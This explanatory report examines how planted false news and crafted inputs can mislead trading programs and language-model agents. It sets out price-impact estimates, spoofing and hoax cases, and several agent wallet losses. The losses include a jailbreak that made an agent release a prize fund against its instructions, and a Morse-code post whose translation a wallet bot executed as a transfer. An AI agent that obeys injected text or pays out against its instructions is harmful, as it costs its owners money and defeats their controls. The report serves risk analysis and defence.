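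price move ≈ *σ* × √(*Q* / *V*)

Here *σ* is the stock's typical daily price movement, *Q* is the value of the orders and *V* is the value that normally trades in a day. Suppose *σ* is 2% for two stocks, one very heavily traded and one fairly obscure:

| | Heavily traded stock | Obscure stock |
|---|---|---|
| Normal trading per day | $10 billion | $50 million |
| Agents' orders as a share of that | 1.6% | 320% |
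| Price move under the rule | 0.25% | 3.6%, but the rule no longer applies |

In the first stock, the agents' orders would be hard to distinguish from ordinary trading. A move of 0.25% is an eighth of the stock's typical daily move. That estimate may be too low, because the rule describes orders spread over hours, while agents reading the same post could all trade within seconds. The American market is open for 390 minutes a day, so $160 million is about six minutes of normal trading in this stock.

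In the second stock, the agents try to buy more than three days' trading volume at once. The rule comes from orders that were a small part of a day's trading, so the 3.6% estimate is not usable here. There would not be enough sellers near the current price, so the price would jump by far more than 3.6%, many orders would go unfilled, or the exchange would halt trading.

Fifty agents could affect a small stock. They would place $800,000 of orders, or 1.6% of its daily trading, and the rule gives 0.25%, the same as for 10,000 agents in the large stock. But fewer agents probably follow an obscure company, and nobody has published a count of how many read a given feed.

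The calculation also assumes that every agent is fooled by the story, has $20,000 to spend and is free to buy. At the 62% success rate of the main test, the orders shrink to about $99 million and the move in the large stock to 0.2%. With a cap of $2,000 per agent, 10,000 agents would place $20 million of orders and move the price by 0.09%. Compared with the original calculation, the cap cuts the value of orders by seven eighths but the price move by only about two thirds, because the move grows with the square root of order value. A false story that urges selling may produce smaller orders, since an agent can't sell a stock it doesn't own unless its owner allows short selling.

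### What tests on past prices leave out

In all the financial simulations of trading agents described here, the agent trades against past prices, which don't change in response to its trades. In a real market, other traders respond. Some would notice a sudden rise without a credible reason and sell, which would shrink the effect. Others use momentum-following programs that would buy because the price was rising, which would enlarge it. These simulations can't show whether the effect would shrink or grow overall.

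The simulations also understate the harm false news can do, because a fake story about an arrest doesn't change the recorded price, and an agent that sells gets the normal price for its shares. If people and other programs believed the story too, the price would fall before the agent sold and might recover after a denial. This happened to the whole American market in 2013, when a hoax on the Associated Press's Twitter account briefly moved prices. An agent that sold at the bottom and bought back later would lose much more than the simulations suggest.

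The simulations also leave out denials and surveillance. In a real market, a company can contradict a false report within minutes. Wang and Saxena did not test the false claim alongside real reports that contradict it, which they leave to future work. A broker might also notice thousands of customers' agents placing the same order at the same moment, a social media company can delete the post, and an investigator can look for whoever traded just before the post appeared.

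The studies mostly leave out the attacker's expenses and risks, including that last one. Wang and Saxena put the cost of writing a false story at under one cent. But a post from a new account may never reach an agent, and most of the experiments place the false item directly in the agent's news. Sua and colleagues state that they assume the attacker's posts get through.

To make money, the attacker also has to trade. If he buys $1 million of the heavily traded stock before the post and the price rises 0.25%, he gains $2,500 before fees, assuming he can sell at the top. The obscure stock could rise far more, but $1 million is 2% of its daily trading, so by the same rule his own purchase would push the price up by almost 0.3% before anyone read the post. He would then have to sell while the agents were still buying, using a brokerage account registered in someone's name.

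Both Na and colleagues and Yan and colleagues simplified the victim's trading by charging no fees and assuming that every order went through at the recorded price, which favours strategies that trade often. Investigating a real loss would require a record of which texts the agent had read before each trade and where they came from. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found that only one of the systems it reviewed logs the path from evidence to trade. Without such a log, an owner might see that his agent bought at a bad moment but never learn that someone had written a text to cause the purchase.

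## Real cases of crafted inputs misleading trading systems

In late 2007, two Norwegian day traders began using small purchases to make money from a broker's trading program. Others have since moved markets with false news or orders they meant to cancel, and some have tricked language models into giving money away. In several of these cases, nobody knows whether programs or people made the first mistaken trades.

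### Two day traders and a market maker

Timber Hill, a unit of the American company Interactive Brokers, ran a program that offered to buy and sell certain shares on the Oslo exchange all day. The program earned the difference between its buying price and its higher selling price. Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case* names two traders, Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, who did not know each other but noticed the same flaw. The program adjusted its prices after every trade, however few shares had changed hands.

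Norway's Supreme Court, Norges Høyesterett (2012), explained how they exploited this. A trader bought a large block of shares from the program, then made a series of small purchases, and the program raised its prices after each one. When its buying price was high enough, he sold everything back. Both men also did the reverse, pushing the price down with small sales. The method worked only in shares that few other people traded, and usually had to be completed within minutes.

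Suppose the program buys at 99.50 kroner and sells at 100.50, and raises both prices by 0.25 each time someone buys from it. A trader pays 201,000 kroner for 2,000 shares, then makes nine more purchases of ten shares each, which brings the program's buying price to 102 kroner. His 2,090 shares cost about 210,200 kroner and would fetch about 213,200 if the program bought them all at once. In reality, the program lowered its prices again as he sold.

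Prosecutors listed 42 such episodes for one man and 30 for the other, between November 2007 and March 2008. The men made gross profits of 243,000 and 156,442 kroner respectively, or about 5,800 and 5,200 per episode, though both sometimes lost money. Their purchases were real but gave a false impression of demand. This is the clearest case of a misled program, because Timber Hill's program was on the other side of nearly every trade.

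A district court gave both men suspended prison sentences in 2010, an appeal court acquitted them in 2011, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal on 2 May 2012 by three votes to two. Both sides agreed that the trades met the legal definition of market manipulation because they sent misleading signals and produced artificial prices. But the majority concluded, "with doubt", that lawmakers had not meant to punish such conduct. Expert witnesses said the market accepted it. The men had traded openly and on a small scale, and had probably misled no other traders. They had also exposed a flaw that Timber Hill then removed. The majority hesitated to make it a crime for investors to adapt to a program's predictable behaviour, especially since a firm might find it cheaper to tolerate some losses than to write a perfect program.

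Justice Tønder, for the minority, replied that the men's only purpose was to profit from a price they had made artificial. A human dealer would soon have noticed the losses and stopped, but the program repeated its mistake for months. He thought the men should have told the regulator about the flaw. He also doubted that Timber Hill was the only party affected, because the swings in one share had disturbed derivatives sold by a Norwegian bank.

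The majority relied partly on how little harm the men had done, so the ruling would not necessarily protect someone who did the same thing with millions. The majority also applied rules based on a 2003 directive that the European Union has since replaced.

### Spoofing and the 2010 flash crash

Navinder Sarao, trading from London, misled the market with orders he meant to cancel. The orders were for the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), a release by the CFTC, the American regulator of futures markets, describes how his program placed four to six exceptionally large sell orders a few price steps away from the best offer. The program moved the orders whenever the market moved, so that hardly anyone could trade with them. Other traders saw a large supply and had reason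 to expect the price to fall.

On 6 May 2010, Sarao ran this program for more than four hours. It changed its orders over 81,000 times, and only 81 contracts traded. The orders were worth between $170 million and just over $200 million, and made up 20–29% of all sell orders in the market.

In the flash crash of May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen. Shares in the consulting company Accenture fell from about $40 to one cent and recovered within minutes. The cause of the crash is still in dispute.

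*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official 2010 explanation of the crash. In an already nervous market, a mutual fund company began an automated sale of 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price, so it sold faster as trading grew heavier. The investigators had the complete order book, but James Moser, who oversaw the CFTC's work on the report, later admitted that they had not looked for spoofing, according to Treasury & Risk (2015).

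In April 2015 the CFTC alleged that Sarao had helped create the conditions for the crash. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in November 2016, and a court ordered him to pay more than $38 million. Sarao admitted that his orders had contributed to an extreme imbalance between buy and sell orders. According to the official findings, that imbalance contributed to a sudden shortage of willing traders, which contributed to the crash. The court did not find that he alone had caused the crash.

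In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) gave reasons to doubt that Sarao played a large part. They examined every change to the order book, millisecond by millisecond, and found that large orders far from the current price had almost no effect on later prices. They concluded that Sarao's spoofing was highly unlikely to have caused the crash, and that the mutual fund's sale and the nervous market were enough to explain it. The timing also counts against a direct effect, since Sarao cancelled his program's orders at 2:40 p.m. New York time, about a minute before the steepest fall began. But Aldrich and colleagues concede that some trading programs may have been watching for the order imbalances that spoofing creates and driven other traders away, which nobody can now disprove.

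The mutual fund's program followed its owner's instructions, and nobody had to mislead it. Kirilenko and colleagues found from account records that high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, followed the same trading pattern during the crash as on the three previous days. These traders and slower intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. This evidence doesn't show which programs, if any, sold because of Sarao's orders.

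The evidence that he manipulated prices at all is much stronger. The court found that he succeeded on at least 12 days between 2010 and 2014 and made tens of thousands of attempts by April 2015. He admitted this as part of a settlement, which gave him a reason to accept the regulator's wording, but the records of his orders support the basic facts.

### False news in 2013 and 2023

Shortly after 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report falsely that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow fell by 143 points, or 1%, in about two minutes and had recovered by 1:18, according to Dawn's *How a phony tweet and computer trades sank stocks*. KQED cites a Reuters estimate that the fall briefly cut the value of the S&P 500 by $136.5 billion. That figure counts all the companies' shares, most of which nobody sold, so only people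 who traded in those few minutes made lasting gains or losses.

Some trading programs could already read Twitter. One supplier had offered its clients software for this since 2009, and earlier that April American regulators had allowed companies to announce important news on social media. Irene Aldridge, a consultant to hedge funds, told Dawn that many systems just counted positive and negative words. Joe Saluzzi, a critic of high-speed trading, thought programs might have sold in response to the tweet itself. Adam Sussman of the research firm Tabb Group also blamed programs, because he expected professional investors to look for a second source before acting.

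The timing suggests that trading programs did not react to the tweet itself. Eric Hunsader, whose company Nanex studies market data, found that high-frequency traders first reacted 15 seconds after the tweet, although their programs normally respond within milliseconds (Gandel, 2013, *Tweet Retreat*). He concluded that people had sold first and that programs had followed the falling price. If he is right, the hoax misled many programs that never read it. The delay does not prove this, because a program might also have waited for other accounts to repeat the news. Karppi and Crawford, in *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash*, consider causal claims difficult to establish because events moved so fast and firms keep their algorithms secret.

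The hackers stole the agency's account to post fabricated news because few traders would have believed it from a stranger. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Computer Hacking Conspiracy Charges Unsealed Against Members of Syrian Electronic Army* announced hacking charges against three Syrians in 2016. According to The Washington Times (2018), prosecutors indicted two of them in 2018 while they were still at large, and the third had pleaded guilty to related crimes.

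On 22 May 2023, a fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon spread on Twitter without any such theft. Many of the accounts that shared it had blue check marks, which had once meant that Twitter had verified the owner but were now available to anyone who subscribed. Michigan Public (2023) reports that one of these accounts impersonated Bloomberg News. Nick Waters of the investigative group Bellingcat pointed out that a fence in the picture blended into the crowd barriers and that no witnesses had posted anything. The local fire department confirmed that there was no explosion.

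Snopes cites a market fall of 0.26% four minutes after a prominent user posted the claim, and says only that the image may have caused a dip. That caution is justified. Suppose the market's daily moves have a standard deviation of 1%. If prices move randomly through the 390-minute trading day, the standard deviation over four minutes is

1% × √(4/390) ≈ 0.10%

A fall of 0.26% is about 2.6 times that, and would happen by chance roughly every two days. The 2013 fall of 1% in two minutes was about 14 times the corresponding figure, so coincidence is not a plausible explanation.

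Nobody has shown what trading programs did in response to the Pentagon image. An expert named Vulkan told DW that the algorithms of most hedge funds he knew would not overreact to such a brief move, and might handle it better than people. He was speaking only about those funds, whose algorithms may behave quite differently from an agent that reads social media.

### Language-model agents that hold money

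Some language-model agents control cryptocurrency wallets. An attacker who gets one of these agents to pay them makes money without having to predict any price, and nobody can reverse the payment unless the recipient cooperates.

In the Freysa contest of November 2024, players paid for each message they sent to an AI agent whose instructions forbade it to release the prize fund. After 481 failed attempts, one player won about $47,000 with a message that led the model to treat its function for sending money out as one for receiving it. This was a jailbreak, since a user's message got the model to break its instructions, but it was not theft, because the organisers had invited the attempts.

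AIXBT, an agent that comments on cryptocurrencies, lost 55.5 ether on 18 March 2025. Na and colleagues count this among attacks by adversarial input, and their reference to the incident describes fraudulent prompts sent through the agent's dashboard. AIXBT's operator said that an intruder had broken into that dashboard, a private control panel. If so, this was mainly account theft, since someone who controls the dashboard hardly needs to trick the agent.

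A loss in May 2026 fits the definition of prompt injection better. A service called Bankr had created a crypto wallet for the chatbot Grok, and the wallet responded to posts from Grok's account on X. According to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, a stranger posted a message in Morse code, and Grok reportedly translated it into English in a public reply. Bankr's bot treated the reply as a command and transferred the money. The attacker did not steal a key or password. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* adds that the attacker had first sent the wallet a digital token that unlocked its transfer tools.

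Grok only translated a text, which is normally harmless. The money was lost because Bankr's bot treated anything in Grok's public posts as an instruction from the wallet's owner. The AI Incident Database gives estimates of the loss from $150,000 to $200,000, and Bankr says that about 80% of the funds came back. The attacker's post has disappeared, so outsiders cannot check its exact wording.

Agents also lose money without an attack. An OpenAI employee's agent accidentally sent a large sum to someone who had begged for money. A report that Na and colleagues cite puts the sum at $442,000, while Live Bitcoin News' *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok’s Wallet* puts it at $250,000. The plea was a kind of persuasion, but the size of the mistake suggests that the agent mainly lacked a spending limit.

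The largest loss was a theft in late October 2026, when hackers took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Futurism's report on Binance's investigation describes months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal said in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that this tool, one of Binance's own, was the only new part of the attack. The case is poor evidence about market manipulation because the thieves took the assets directly and did not need to mislead anyone about a price.

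### What stands between an attacker and a profit

Someone who manipulates a share price usually has to trade to profit from it, which exposes them to safeguards that a wallet thief can avoid.

Spreading false news to profit from a trade is generally fraud or market manipulation, whether it deceives a person or a program. Wang and Saxena note that regulators apply existing manipulation rules to social media. A specific US ban on spoofing took effect only in July 2011, after the flash crash, so the CFTC had to rely on the older ban on price manipulation for trading that day. In a 2011 case cited by Norway's Supreme Court, the European Union's highest court ruled that an artificial price need not last any minimum time to count as manipulation. A trader had pushed a share down to €73 for one second and bought 4,350 shares, which were worth about €31,000 more when the price soon returned to €80.15.

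Penalties deter people only if the chance of being caught is high enough. Sarao had to give up $12.9 million and pay a penalty of twice that amount. If *G* is the gain and *p* the chance of getting caught, the expected profit under such a penalty is

(1 − *p*)*G* − 2*pG* = *G*(1 − 3*p*)

This is positive whenever *p* is below one third. The calculation leaves out prison and the lifelong trading ban that Sarao also received, both of which make the crime less attractive.

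Brokers have to verify their customers' identities. In the E-mini records that Kirilenko and colleagues used, every trade carried account identifiers for the buyer and the seller, visible to the regulator but not to the public. An investigator can therefore look for accounts that traded just before a false report. Stolen or borrowed identities weaken this protection. The person who emptied Grok's wallet needed no brokerage account, and his X account went offline within minutes, according to Live Bitcoin News.

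Order surveillance often works slowly. The Oslo exchange's software flagged the two day traders several times from December 2007. The exchange assigned an investigator in February and halted trading in one of the shares on 14 March. Sarao continued for almost five years after the flash crash. Surveillance provides evidence for a later case, but the manipulator may have made many profitable trades by then.

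**Trading halts** give people time to notice a mistake. During the flash crash, the Chicago exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds to prevent a chain of automatic sales. Traders could place and cancel orders during the pause but could not trade, and prices recovered soon afterwards. The pause may not fully explain the recovery. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of trades in a large S&P 500 fund were up to 90 seconds out of date, and that the recovery began just after the data feed started to label them as late. They call this explanation preliminary. The 2013 hoax moved prices by only 1%, too little to halt the whole American stock market, which requires a 7% fall in the S&P 500.

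**Position limits** restrict how much one trader may hold in certain markets. An attacker who had bet $10 million against the index before the 2013 hoax and closed the bet at the lowest point would have made about $100,000. With a limit of $1 million, he would have made about $10,000. He could spread the bet over several accounts, but that would give investigators more to find. A similar cap on each agent's orders limits the damage to the victim.

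**Human approval** lets someone look for a second source before a trade, as Sussman expected professionals to do in 2013. It also delays the trade, and people can believe false news too. If Hunsader is right, people made the first bad trades that day. Approval is probably more useful for wallet transfers, since a person asked to send a stranger $150,000 has an obvious reason to refuse.

### Retail trading agents and their regulators

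In 2026 Robinhood opened a test version of a service that lets customers connect another company's language-model agent to their brokerage accounts. According to Wang and Saxena, the connection uses the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that agents use to call outside tools. Public.com has followed, and so has Interactive Brokers, whose Timber Hill unit the Norwegian traders had exploited.

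The broker can control the account and its orders, but because the customer chooses the agent, the broker may know little about what the agent reads. If a false report makes the agent sell, the broker receives an ordinary order from an authorised customer. Surveillance designed to catch manipulators may not flag the order, because the customer is the victim. Even a burst of identical orders might be a response to real news.

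American lawmakers have begun asking the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, how it will supervise such agents. Central banks have mostly focused on the risks to financial stability. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) warned that firms using AI could take increasingly similar positions and amplify a shock. The Financial Stability Board, a body of central banks, finance ministries and regulators, warned in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that generative AI could increase fraud and disinformation in markets.

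A single false post that many agents read could cause both dangers. Existing rules cover whoever plants the post. They are less clear about who should pay when a customer's agent acts on it, since the customer, the broker and the agent's developer each control only part of the system.

### Manipulation that leaves no record

The known cases are not a representative sample, because investigators are more likely to catch repeat manipulators. If each episode had an independent 2% chance of leading to a case, someone who did it 42 times, like one of the Norwegian traders, would face a 57% chance of prosecution. Someone who manipulated the market once for a modest profit might never come to anyone's attention, and the trades would look like a lucky guess.

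Detection also depends on what investigators look for. Investigators of the flash crash missed Sarao's spoofing at first, even though the crash was one of the most closely studied events in market history. Prosecutors need a suspect they can identify and bring to court. When they drop a case or settle it quietly, the evidence may never become public.

The agent incidents described here all involve transfers of cryptocurrency, and none involves planted news that made a retail agent buy or sell shares. One reason may be that cryptocurrency payments appear on a public ledger, while trades in a brokerage account are private and the account's owner may blame the market for a bad one. Brokers' customers could therefore already have lost money to planted news without knowing it. Another reason may be that the brokers' products are so new.
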